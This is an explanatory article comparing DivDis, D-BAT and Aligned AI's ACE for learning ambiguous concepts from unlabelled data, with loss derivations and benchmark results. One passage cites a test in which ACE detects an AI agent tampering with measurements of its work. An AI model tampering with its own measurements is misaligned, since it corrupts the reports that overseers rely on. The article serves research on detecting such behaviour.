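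The main experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of images of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every image from the source data whose background didn't match the bird, so the background predicted the bird perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Adding the label-based choice to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. Lee and colleagues' version of the gradient penalty, also with two models, scored 33.4%.

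On the digit-and-vehicle images, where reweighting had done no better than guessing, DivDis scored above 75%, and one target label was enough to pick the right head. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection, DivDis scored 90.4% using labelled images from some hospitals and about 600,000 unlabelled ones from another. The best of the five other methods compared scored 86.7%. This result shows that DivDis works at scale on real data, but it is weaker evidence that the heads learned meaningful alternatives, because the dataset was not built around two known concepts.

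### D-BAT: training a second model to contradict the first

Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at about the same time. It trains whole models one after another. The first, $h_1$, gets ordinary training and usually learns the easiest feature. The second, $h_2$, learns the source labels while a penalty discourages it from agreeing with $h_1$ on unlabelled examples:

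$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2)\right)$$

The first sum runs over labelled source examples and the second over unlabelled examples $\tilde{x}$, with $\alpha$ as the weight of the penalty. For two classes, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right)$$

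where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 for that example, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 90% sure of "cow", that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71, using natural logarithms. If one is 90% sure of "cow" and the other 90% sure of "camel", the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is only 0.20.

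D-BAT relies on a worst-case argument. The error of $h_1$ on the target data is its rate of disagreement with the intended classifier. If the intended classifier fits the source data perfectly, this error cannot exceed the disagreement between $h_1$ and whichever classifier disagrees with it most on the target data while also fitting the source data. D-BAT searches for that classifier, both to estimate how wrong $h_1$ might be and to provide an alternative. The models could also train at the same time, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable, and it tended to lose the simplest classifier, which may be the intended one.

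In Pagliardini and colleagues' first experiment, each digit had its own colour in the source data and a random colour at test time. An ordinary network identified 12.3% of the digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models identified 90.2%. For digits joined to clothing, accuracy on the clothing rose from 52.9% to 94.8%, and for digits joined to vehicles, accuracy on the vehicles rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. They selected the better model using labelled validation images in which the misleading feature was random, so these results also depend on some information about the new setting.

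They then tried unlabelled data that differed from the test data. For the vehicle task, the unlabelled images contained frogs, cats and other things but no cars or trucks. D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0%, still above chance. On Camelyon17, it scored 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different one, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. On a dataset of 65 kinds of household and office objects, the better D-BAT model did not clearly outperform ordinary training.

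Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the second model can satisfy the loss without learning a new concept. If source and target images are easy to tell apart, it can keep using the background and reverse its answer whenever an image looks like target data. It then fits the source labels and disagrees with the first model on the target data.

### What each loss assumes about the target data

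Whether either method finds the right pair of concepts depends on the mix rate. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the target data, that grass and sand are too, and that the mix rate is 10%, so animal and background disagree on one photograph in ten. Cows on grass and camels on sand then make up 45% each, and the two unusual combinations 5% each. The mutual information between a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier is

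$$0.9 \times \log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \times \log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

DivDis would therefore penalise the pair of heads it is supposed to find. With balanced answers, the penalty reaches zero only if the heads disagree on half of the target photographs. The two concepts give different labels to only 10% of the photographs, so the heads must also disagree on another 40% where the concepts give the same label, such as ordinary cows on grass.

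D-BAT's penalty is large on every photograph where the two models agree, so it penalises the correct pair on 90% of this target data. The table gives both penalties for a correct pair at other mix rates. The D-BAT values are for classifiers that are each 99% sure of every answer.

| Mix rate | DivDis penalty on the correct pair (bits) | D-BAT average penalty on the correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 3.53 |
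| 25% | 0.19 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

DivDis thus assumes that the concepts are unrelated in the target data, while D-BAT assumes that they are opposites. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT makes the second model switch to the other feature under this same assumption, that the two features conflict on every unlabelled example.

A penalty on the correct pair doesn't guarantee failure, because training on the source labels counteracts it. A head that calls ordinary cows on grass "camel" in the target data will probably make the same mistake on source photographs, unless the network can distinguish the two sets. In the digit-and-clothing test, the digit was random, so the concepts disagreed on only about half the images, and D-BAT still did well. The weight of the penalty, $\alpha$, also matters. Pagliardini and colleagues had to use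 values from 1 down to one millionth in different experiments, and they warn that too large a weight can force the second model into errors when the first already generalises well.

Pagliardini and colleagues also argued that mutual information, the measure Lee and colleagues used, was the wrong one, because it treats two models that always contradict each other as having no diversity. In their simple test task, where the concepts conflicted on every unlabelled point, maximising disagreement found the intended classifier and minimising mutual information did not. But Lee and colleagues had designed their method for target data in which all combinations of the concepts occur, and each measure suits the kind of data its group had in mind.

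### Changing the unlabelled data and the network

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods at different mix rates. They also built a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the training order. They assumed throughout that someone would pick the best model afterwards, so a poor result means that none of the models was good.

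They began with points on a square, where the intended rule divides the points with a vertical line and the rival rule with a horizontal one. The labelled points lie in two opposite quarters, where the rules agree. They fixed the first model on the rival rule and worked out what the second would learn. If the rules conflict on all the unlabelled points, D-BAT learns the vertical line and DivDis learns a diagonal halfway between the two. If the rules conflict on half the unlabelled points, DivDis learns the vertical line, while D-BAT learns the exact reverse of the first model, which contradicts even the source labels.

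Neural networks trained on the digit-and-vehicle images showed the same pattern. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points away from these values. Adjusting the penalty weight or training more models did not restore the lost accuracy. An engineer with unlabelled data does not know the mix rate, so using either method requires a guess about the new environment that its loss function does not make explicit. ACE instead takes a minimum mix rate as a parameter. Daniels and colleagues later saw the same two peaks for DivDis and D-BAT when they averaged over six datasets.

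Benoit and colleagues then held the data fixed and varied the network's architecture (its internal layout) and its pretraining (the general training it receives before the task). On both Waterbirds without exceptions and the household and office objects, the second-best combination scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No combination was best on both datasets. The network with the highest score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was not the best choice for either method on either dataset.

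More candidates did not make up for a worse network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether the method trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its accuracy declined in another test with as many as 64 heads.

A theorem in the same paper explains why disagreement alone cannot be enough. For $n$ target examples, there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that all fit the source data, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the target examples, and none of them doing better than chance. The case of four photographs is small enough to write out. If the right answers are 1111, consider these seven sets of answers:

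$$0000,\ 1100,\ 0011,\ 1010,\ 0101,\ 1001,\ 0110$$

Any two of the seven labellings differ on at least two of the four photographs, so the set is very diverse, yet none gets more than two photographs right. A flexible enough network could produce all seven while fitting the source labels. In practice, networks learn some patterns much more readily than others, and DivDis and D-BAT depend on this to find concepts that people would recognise.

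Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network can depend on the unlabelled data. They paired the same labelled images with two different sets of unlabelled ones. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a plain layered network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image-recognition network. With the other, the plain network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 77.0%. They constructed the sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens.

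Concept extrapolation still needs a prior, and the choice of network in effect supplies part of it. If the intended concept is hard for that network to learn, training for more disagreement may only produce more wrong hypotheses.

### Cheaper and more varied collections

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that training many disagreeing models also takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair requires one comparison for two models but 2,016 for 64. Some newer work aims to explore the Rashomon set without retraining. This set contains all the models whose accuracy on a task is within a small margin of a reference model's.

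Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, start from one trained network and leave its weights alone. They insert extra layers that stretch and shift the network's internal signals, all controlled by a short list of numbers $z$. Setting $z$ to zero gives back the original network, and other values give variants of it. An evolutionary search tries many values of $z$, scores the variants and concentrates on the regions that score well. The score is

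$$\mathrm{Div}(z) \times \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta(z)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Div}(z)$ measures how much the variant's predictions differ from the original's, $\Delta(z)$ is the proportional change in training loss, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a variant whose loss is 5% higher keeps 61% of its diversity score, and one whose loss is 10% higher keeps 14%.

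For a standard set of small colour photographs, the search produced 162 candidates in about two minutes. Retraining took more than three hours but gave more varied models in most comparisons. With the two larger networks, the search found no acceptable variants when $z$ had 16 or more numbers, so it explored only models close to the original.

The more serious obstacle for concept extrapolation is that DIVERSE measures diversity on the training images, where animal and background classifiers agree. If both are confident, $\mathrm{Div}(z)$ is close to zero, and the search barely favours a variant that has switched from background to animal. Measuring diversity on target images would remove this problem, but we would again have to choose how much disagreement to require. Eerlings and colleagues also caution that their variants may not differ in ways that people can interpret.

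Simpler kinds of model allow a more thorough search. *REALITrees* (2026) works with decision trees, which classify by a series of explicit tests, and lists all the trees that perform nearly as well as the best one instead of relying on random variation to produce different ones. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses networks that first score an image on named concepts and then classify it from those scores. Five of its models recognised beavers using different combinations of physical traits, behaviour and surroundings. A person can read such differences directly if someone has already named the concepts that matter.

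## How ACE works step by step

DivDis and D-BAT each build an assumption about the mix rate into the loss. ACE instead lets an engineer choose a lower bound for the true mix rate. Training then pushes two heads to disagree on that share of the target data, with no penalty for agreeing on the rest. Daniels and colleagues, who published the algorithm in September 2025, describe its aim as disagreement that is both confident and selective.

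### Mix rate and disagreement groups

Write 0 for a cow or for grass, and 1 for a camel or for sand. Each photograph then has a pair of values, one for the animal and one for the background. The source data contain only cows on grass, (0,0), and camels on sand, (1,1). The target data also contain cows on sand, (0,1), and camels on grass, (1,0). The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) are the disagreement groups, and the mix rate $r$ is the sum of their shares of the target data:

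$$r = r_{(0,1)} + r_{(1,0)}$$

If 64 target photographs include 10 cows on sand and 6 camels on grass, the mix rate is 16/64, or 25%, and the group rates are about 16% for cows on sand and 9% for camels on grass.

ACE needs an assumed lower bound $\bar r_g$ for each group $g$. In the simplest version, the engineer chooses a bound for the total and splits it equally among the groups. A lower bound is easier to supply than an exact rate. Someone collecting photographs from zoos might not know whether 30% or 60% will break the old pattern, but could be fairly sure that at least 10% will. Daniels and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a total bound of either 0.1 or 0.5.

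### One training step

Training uses small batches. For images, each batch has 32 labelled source examples and 64 unlabelled target examples. Every example passes through one shared network and then through two heads, each of which gives a probability that the example belongs to class 1.

ACE trains both heads on the source examples in the ordinary way, giving them the same labels and penalizing each for wrong or low-confidence answers. This keeps both heads consistent with all the labelled data the designers provided.

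On the target examples, ACE works out how likely each example is to belong to each disagreement group, according to the heads' current answers. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two heads' probabilities for class 1, then

$$P_{(0,1)} = (1-p_1)\,p_2 \qquad\qquad P_{(1,0)} = p_1\,(1-p_2)$$

Suppose the heads give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for a photograph of a cow on sand. The photograph's probability is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for group (0,1) and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for group (1,0). The table adds three more photographs. The algorithm uses only the probabilities, not the descriptions in the first column.

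| Target photograph | Head 1 | Head 2 | Probability of (0,1) | Probability of (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Camel on sand | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cow on grass | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Next, ACE ranks the target examples separately for each group and selects the top $k$. With $N$ target examples in the batch,

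$$k_g = \lfloor N \bar r_g \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 64 target examples and a total bound of 0.5 split equally, $k$ is 64 × 0.25 = 16 for each group. With a total bound of 0.1, it is 3. If the four photographs in the table were the whole batch and $k$ were 1, ACE would select the cow on sand for (0,1) and the camel on grass for (1,0).

ACE then treats the group's labels as true for the selected examples. For the cow on sand, head 1 gets the label 0 and head 2 gets the label 1, as if a person had supplied them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the group probability:

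$$-\log 0.32 = -\log 0.4 - \log 0.8 \approx 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.14$$

Most of this loss comes from head 1, which leaned towards "camel" and now has the label "cow". With this kind of loss, the gradient for each head's raw score is proportional to the gap between its probability and its label, which is 0.6 for head 1 and 0.2 for head 2. If the update moves the heads to 0.5 and 0.85, the group probability rises to 0.425 and the loss falls to 0.86. The updated heads then produce new rankings for the next batch.

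Averaging within each group and adding the source losses gives a total of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_2) + \alpha \sum_{g} \frac{1}{k_g} \sum_{x \in \text{top } k_g} -\log P_g(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the target part. Daniels and colleagues used weights between 1 and 8, depending on the dataset. Examples outside the top $k$ contribute nothing, so the camel on sand and the ordinary cow on grass exert no pressure on either head.

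### Why the bound starts at zero

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of procedure self-training, because the model learns from its own predictions as though they were correct labels. It can reinforce early mistakes. If the heads briefly disagree about a camel on sand because the picture is dark, ACE may select that picture, train the heads to disagree about it more strongly, and select it again.

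To reduce this risk, ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it by equal amounts after each epoch (one pass through the training data). For example, if the bound rises from 0 to 0.5 over five epochs and each batch has 64 target examples, $k$ for each group is 0, 4, 8, 12 and then 16. The heads first train only on the source labels, then also have to disagree about the few most likely examples, and later about more doubtful ones.

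After the first epoch, both heads will probably rely mostly on the background, since that is the easier feature. The ranking can still identify the right photographs if the animal has some effect on the heads' confidence. Suppose the heads give "camel" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92 for a cow on sand, and 0.99 each for a camel on sand. Both heads classify both animals as camels, but the probability of (0,1) is 0.092 for the cow and about 0.01 for the camel, so the cow ranks higher. If the animal had no effect on the network's outputs, the ranking would contain no information about it, and the heads would first disagree on photographs that lowered their confidence for other reasons.

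Daniels and colleagues compared training with and without the gradual increase. Raising the bound gradually helped a great deal when the final bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but only modestly when the final bound was 0.1. This makes sense if the damage comes from selecting too many examples too early, since ACE never selects many with a bound of 0.1.

### Confident disagreement on only some examples

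Two heads can satisfy DivDis by both giving 0.5 for every target photograph. Neither answer then helps predict the other, so their mutual information is zero, and if the classes are balanced, their overall proportions are right too. Under ACE, the same two heads would have a group probability of 0.25 on every selected photograph, for a loss of 1.39 per photograph. They can bring that loss close to zero only by giving opposite answers with near certainty.

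ACE is selective, whereas D-BAT penalises agreement on every target example. At a mix rate of 10%, D-BAT's average loss was 3.53 for a correct pair of classifiers, each 99% sure of its answers. For the same pair, ACE's average loss for each group would be 0.02 at that mix rate or higher, provided the total bound was no more than 10%.

Confidence also affects where the boundary between a head's two answers falls. A network's probabilities usually change gradually between similar inputs, so examples near the boundary get values near 0.5. If the boundary runs through a dense cluster of similar photographs, many of them get uncertain answers, and any that ACE selects add to the loss. Training can lower that loss by moving the boundary into a gap between clusters. Daniels and colleagues trace this idea to the cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning, which is that examples of one class lie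 close together and sparse regions separate the classes.

The assumption is reasonable for cows and camels, because few animals look halfway between them. It suits features such as age or temperature less well, because there may be no gap between their values. This matters to the method's design, as one of the paper's test problems shows. Lee and colleagues had spread points evenly over a square, but Daniels and colleagues used four tight clusters instead, one in the middle of each quarter, to resemble features with two distinct values.

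A low bound weakens the effect. If a batch contains a cluster of 16 cows on sand and $k$ is 3, the boundary can cut through the cluster without increasing the loss, as long as the three most likely members are far from it. A low bound is safer, but it makes the boundary's position depend more on the network's inductive biases.

ACE trains both heads at once. D-BAT finishes training its first model before starting the second, so if the first relies mostly on the background and partly on the animal, the second learns to contradict that mixture. In ACE, a single selected image of a cow on sand pushes one head towards the animal and the other towards the background in the same update, so each can learn its concept more cleanly. Daniels and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this explanation. On data with an incomplete correlation, D-BAT recognised birds far better when its first model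 was trained with background labels, probably because the second model then had a purer background concept to contradict. However, Pagliardini and colleagues had found simultaneous training unstable with D-BAT's own loss, so the benefit depends on the rest of the method.

### When the true concepts reach zero loss

A proper scoring rule scores predictions so that none can score better than the truth. For a method such as ACE, the prediction is a pair of classifiers and the truth is the real pair of concepts. If a loss is not proper in this sense, some wrong pair scores better than the right one, and more thorough training can make the result worse.

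Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE's target loss is proper exactly when each group's assumed bound is no higher than its true rate. Every term is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the loss cannot be below zero. Suppose the two heads match the animal and the background perfectly, so that each cow on sand has probability 1 for group (0,1) and every other photograph has probability 0. If the target data contain at least $k$ cows on sand, the top $k$ are all cows on sand, and their loss is $-\log 1 = 0$. The same holds for camels on grass. But if $k$ is 16 and there are only 10 cows on sand, the top $k$ include six other photographs, so the true concepts have a positive loss rather than the minimum of zero.

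By the same test, D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis only at the rate where the concepts are statistically independent. ACE is proper over a range of mix rates, from its bound up to 100% if the groups are balanced.

The proof treats the target data as one fixed set, but training uses random batches. If a group makes up 25% of the target data, a batch of 64 contains 16 of its members on average, but about 45% of batches contain fewer. Setting the bound exactly at the true rate will therefore give wrong labels to a few examples in nearly half of all batches, even if the heads are perfect. Setting it somewhat lower avoids most of these errors.

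The true concepts reach zero loss, but training may not find them because other pairs can reach zero too. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is also trivially proper, even though two copies of the background classifier satisfy it just as well.

ACE rules out the two copies, since they never disagree, but it leaves many other wrong answers. For example, with 64 target photographs, 16 of each combination, and a total bound of 0.1, $k$ is 3 for each group. One head could classify every photograph by background, and the other could do the same except on three cows on sand and three camels on grass, which it classifies by animal. This pair has zero loss on both source and target data, yet the second head classifies only 38 of the 64 animals correctly, or 59%. The way networks learn makes six arbitrary exceptions unlikely, but the loss does not penalise them.

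In a more realistic failure, similar to one Pagliardini and colleagues described for D-BAT, a model behaves differently on source and target images. If all the source photographs show daylight and the target photographs show dusk, the heads could agree on the daylight images and disagree on the dusk images according to how blurred each one is. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They suggest adding a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of source and target data, which would make it harder for a head to distinguish source images from target images. The other limitation is ACE's sensitivity to the bound.

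### Unequal disagreement groups

Splitting the bound equally assumes that the two groups are about equally common, but in realistic data they often are not. CelebA, for example, is a collection of celebrity photographs. In the version that Daniels and colleagues used, the concepts are hair colour and gender, and the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. At a mix rate of 50%, dark-haired women make up 49% of the target data and blond men 1%. With an equal split, ACE would train on 16 photographs from each batch of 64 as if they showed blond men, although the average batch contains fewer than one such photograph.

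For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a version that combines the groups under a single bound on their total. With a bound of 0.5, it can select 32 of 64 photographs, regardless of how they are split between (0,1) and (1,0).

The combined bound is easier to satisfy, so it also allows another wrong pair of heads. With cows and camels, one head could answer "camel" only if the animal and the background both indicate a camel, and the other could answer "camel" if either does. These heads disagree on exactly the cows on sand and the camels on grass, but always in the direction (0,1). Separate bounds would exclude this pair because the heads never disagree in the direction (1,0).

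How much this matters depends on which errors the designers care about. On the CelebA data, a pair of heads built this way would differ from the true concepts only on blond men, so each head would be wrong on 1% of the photographs. But each head would be wrong about every blond man, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Daniels and colleagues tested both versions on their six datasets. Separate bounds did better on the three balanced datasets, and the combined bound did better on the three unbalanced ones. The choice made a large difference. The researchers knew how each dataset was built, but an engineer with unlabelled data would have to guess both the balance of the groups and the mix rate.

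Sometimes the engineer knows enough to leave a group out. In one application, a model checks whether an AI agent has tampered with several measurements of its work. The agent in that test never tampers when the outcome is good, so the outcome can't be good while the measurements look bad. ACE then needs only the group in which the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. This also shows which head is useful, since it must be the one that answers "bad" whenever the two disagree. For cows and camels, the loss doesn't show which head is useful, so someone has to look at the heads afterwards.

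The proofs cover two concepts, and all the experiments use two heads. Three concepts with two values each can disagree in six ways, and ten can disagree in 1,022. Each way of disagreeing defines a group, which could have its own bound. A combined bound would remove the need to choose one for each group, but it would place fewer restrictions on how the heads differ.

### Choosing settings without target labels

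ACE has settings to choose, including the weight $\alpha$, the learning rate (how large each update is) and when to stop training. Engineers normally keep the values that do best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. However, they cannot use labelled source examples to detect a model that relies only on the background. Labelled target examples would help, but ACE is supposed to work without them.

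Daniels and colleagues instead select models by total validation loss, which adds the source loss on held-out labelled examples to the ACE loss on held-out unlabelled ones. They weight the two parts equally, even when training used a different $\alpha$. For ACE, lower total loss correlated almost perfectly with higher test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate, and it was strong when the mix rate matched the method's assumption.

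Source loss alone would have been a misleading measure of ACE's performance. The models with the lowest source loss tended to do worse on the test data, perhaps because their training put less weight on disagreement.

These results are good evidence that the selection rule works on data with two planned concepts, but weaker evidence for data where the heads could disagree over something irrelevant, because a pair of heads that did so confidently would also have a low total loss. Daniels and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ at each dataset's usual mix rate, typically near 50%, and kept that value for the other mix rates after early trials showed little difference.

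### Estimating the mix rate

Validation loss can also give an estimate of the mix rate. Because ACE averages the loss over the selected examples in each group, selecting more examples does not raise it as long as they belong to that group. Once the bound passes the true rate, ACE also selects examples on which the concepts agree, and the average loss rises.

Suppose 16 of 64 examples belong to a group, and two correct heads are each 99% sure. The average loss is 0.02 for any $k$ up to 16. At $k = 20$, four examples from outside the group raise it to 0.94, and at $k = 24$, eight raise it to 1.55. An engineer who plotted loss against the bound would see it stay flat and then rise, and would choose a bound near the end of the flat stretch.

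In practice, each bound requires a new training run, and the heads adapt to that bound. If the bound is too high, they can lower the loss by learning to disagree on examples where the concepts agree, so the loss climbs less sharply. Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image datasets, using a grid of values for the total bound and the smaller group's bound. The loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two artificial datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA.

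They also needed a rule for how much of a rise to tolerate. Taking the highest bound within a 20% threshold worked reasonably well, but they chose that threshold knowing the true mix rates and test results. It hasn't been tested on a new dataset, so for now an engineer needs some outside knowledge of the target data or has to run many trials and examine the results.

### What "model-agnostic" means

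Aligned AI presented results from ACE well before outsiders could examine the method. A reader of the tank demonstration by Leask and colleagues asked how it worked and was told that details would come in "a forthcoming paper". Fortune (2023) reported that a patent for ACE was pending. That same year, Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to the game CoinRun and described the method as "proprietary" and "model-agnostic", but gave no loss function or training procedure, so readers can't tell from their paper whether the game agent used the version of ACE published in 2025.

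ACE can reasonably be called model-agnostic in the sense that its published loss uses only the probabilities that the heads produce. Unlike a penalty on gradients at a chosen layer, the loss does not depend on the network's internal layout. The input can be a photograph or a sentence. Any network that outputs class probabilities and learns by gradient updates could use ACE. A decision tree does not learn that way, so it would need a different training procedure.

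The top $k$ depends on the whole batch, but with large models a batch of 64 may not fit in memory. Daniels and colleagues therefore run the whole batch through the model once without storing the data needed for an update, then go through it again in small pieces. They used this method for the measurement-tampering tests, on language models with 350 million and one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their other experiments used a standard image network called ResNet50, a text network called BERT, and a very small network for the points on a square.

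ACE has run on several kinds of network, but Daniels and colleagues used only one for each task, so their results do not show whether it works equally well with any model. ACE is probably sensitive to the choice of network, as Benoit and colleagues found DivDis and D-BAT to be, because its loss also relies on the network being biased towards a sensible solution. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, but the heads in ACE's experiments share one network.

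Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, remarks that a well-trained image model could probably solve the tank problem simply because it had already seen enough tanks and forests. The tanks would then be familiar, so a good score would show little about extending a concept to a new setting. To measure how much ACE itself contributes, researchers would have to control what the network already knows.

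Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2023 that ACE, "being model-agnostic, should be able to solve many" other tests of goal misgeneralisation. It may be able to, but being model-agnostic is not evidence that it can. A loss that runs on any suitable network may still fail if the target data don't separate the right features, the bound is too high, or the heads disagree about the lighting rather than the goal.

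## How well ACE separates concepts in images and text

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced the HappyFaces dataset in 2022, three years before Aligned AI published ACE's loss function. The dataset matches Armstrong's example of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. The word always fits the expression in the labelled set, but not in the unlabelled set. An algorithm trains on both sets and must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text.

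HappyFaces is a simplified version of what Aligned AI wants from an agent. An agent that had trained only with adults and then met a baby should notice that its goal had become unclear, reinterpret it, and ask a person if incompatible goals remained. A HappyFaces algorithm only has to retrain once on all the unlabelled photographs, and one question to a person would then settle which classifier to use. Aligned AI considers this a better use of the person's time than asking them to label a single strange image, because the answer applies to every disputed image.

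### Why one feature learned twice scores 0.75

HappyFaces scores algorithms on a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations of text and expression. Suppose an algorithm ignores the faces and returns two copies of a perfect text classifier. One copy is scored as the text classifier and the other as the expression classifier.

| Validation photograph | Share | First copy right about the text? | Second copy right about the expression? |
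|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Smiling, "SAD" | 25% | Yes | No |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | 25% | Yes | No |

The first copy scores 100% and the second 50%, so the average is 75% even though the algorithm has learned nothing about expressions. In general, if the two concepts conflict on a share $r$ of the test images, two perfect copies of one concept average $1 - r/2$. Fixing $r$ at 50% in the validation set stops an algorithm from scoring high merely because conflicts are rare.

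A pair of classifiers also scores 0.75 if one requires both features to be happy and the other requires at least one. The two disagree exactly where they should, on the mismatched photographs, but each is wrong on one of the two mismatched combinations, whichever concept it is supposed to represent.

Aligned AI set two targets. The first was to get both classifiers above 90% accuracy at the lowest possible mix rate in the unlabelled data. The second was to maximise the average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect algorithm would get 1. The best results in 2022 were a score of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an average of 0.903 over the full range. These are 70% and 61% of the way from the floor of 0.75 to a perfect score. An average of 1 is not achievable in practice, because at a mix rate of 0% the unlabelled photographs contain no conflicts to learn from.

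Both results came from the company's own methods, which it had not yet published, and one of these was a variant tuned for low mix rates. DivDis, the only outside method compared, works best at mix rates near 50%, so a range that stopped at 30% did not suit it. These scores are mainly of historical interest, since Daniels and colleagues did not use HappyFaces when they tested the published version of ACE.

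### Clustering and the choice of photographs

One reader of the announcement thought that HappyFaces was more a test of clustering, which means sorting unlabelled examples into groups by similarity, than of unfamiliar situations. The reader proposed sorting the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, then using the labelled photographs to identify the cluster of matching happy faces, A, and the cluster of matching sad faces, B, leaving C and D. One classifier would answer "happy" for A and C, and the other for A and D. The reader did not expect this to win, because the first step ignores the labels, and suggested semi-supervised clustering, which uses labelled and unlabelled examples together.

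This description of the task is largely right. ACE's self-training is a semi-supervised technique that relies on examples of one class lying close together. The recipe also has each classifier give C and D opposite answers, much as ACE's separate bounds require disagreement in both directions.

But the recipe works only if the four clusters match the four combinations of expression and text. Faces also differ in hair, age and lighting. At a mix rate of 10%, the two matching groups might each make up 45% of the photographs and the two mismatched groups 5% each. An algorithm set to find four clusters could easily split the two large groups by hair colour and never isolate the small ones. Labels help because, if smiling people in the labelled set have all kinds of hair, a classifier that relies on hair colour gets many labels wrong. ACE uses the labels throughout training, which should give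 it an advantage over plain clustering. Daniels and colleagues did not compare ACE with any clustering method, so it is unknown whether it has any advantage over good semi-supervised clustering.

Unlabelled images alone are not enough. Domain adaptation, an older family of methods, uses unlabelled target data, often to make a network represent source and target examples similarly. Pagliardini and colleagues found that the domain adaptation methods they examined could not improve on ordinary training when the spurious correlation was complete. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) suggests this is because such matching often aligns backgrounds, genders or colours instead of the features that determine the label. These methods also return only one classifier, so even a successful method would not show that the labels were ambiguous.

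The discussion of HappyFaces also covered how much of their own knowledge engineers may build into a solution. Someone could crop each photograph, train one classifier on the part with the face and another on the part with the text, and score very well. Aligned AI asked people not to do this, because they would be using their own knowledge of what the features were. The reader who had raised clustering agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but would want a commercial safety product to contain that kind of knowledge. The company replied that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of software that monitors a deployed system and helps its engineers when features that used to occur together no longer do. For that purpose, learning both concepts matters more than a high score on one of them.

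Another reader pointed to Waterbirds as a more natural test. Its spurious correlation is incomplete, but one could remove the exceptions. Lee and colleagues had done this earlier in 2022 for Waterbirds, CelebA and a text dataset called MultiNLI. The criticism was fair, and the 2025 tests of ACE included all three datasets. Waterbirds is only somewhat more natural, though, because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. CelebA is more natural than Waterbirds because its pictures of blond men and dark-haired women are ordinary photographs.

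HappyFaces also inspired a competition in France, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). Entrants received 20,000 labelled faces on which the word "old" or "young" always matched the person's age, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones on which it matched half the time. They had to recognise age, so a classifier that read only the text would score 50%. DivDis scored 64% after training on part of the data. On a practice dataset with hair colour in place of age, it scored 97%.

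The mix rate does not explain the low score for age, because 50% is the rate that suits DivDis. Age is harder to see than hair colour, and there is no natural gap between young and old faces. A good result on HappyFaces therefore gives little reason to expect one when the intended concept is subtle. EffiSciences named the winners but gave no scores, so it is unclear how much the entrants improved on 64%.

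### Six datasets at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the published version of ACE on six datasets with complete spurious correlation. The table's last column shows how conflicts are divided in the usual target data, where they make up half the examples.

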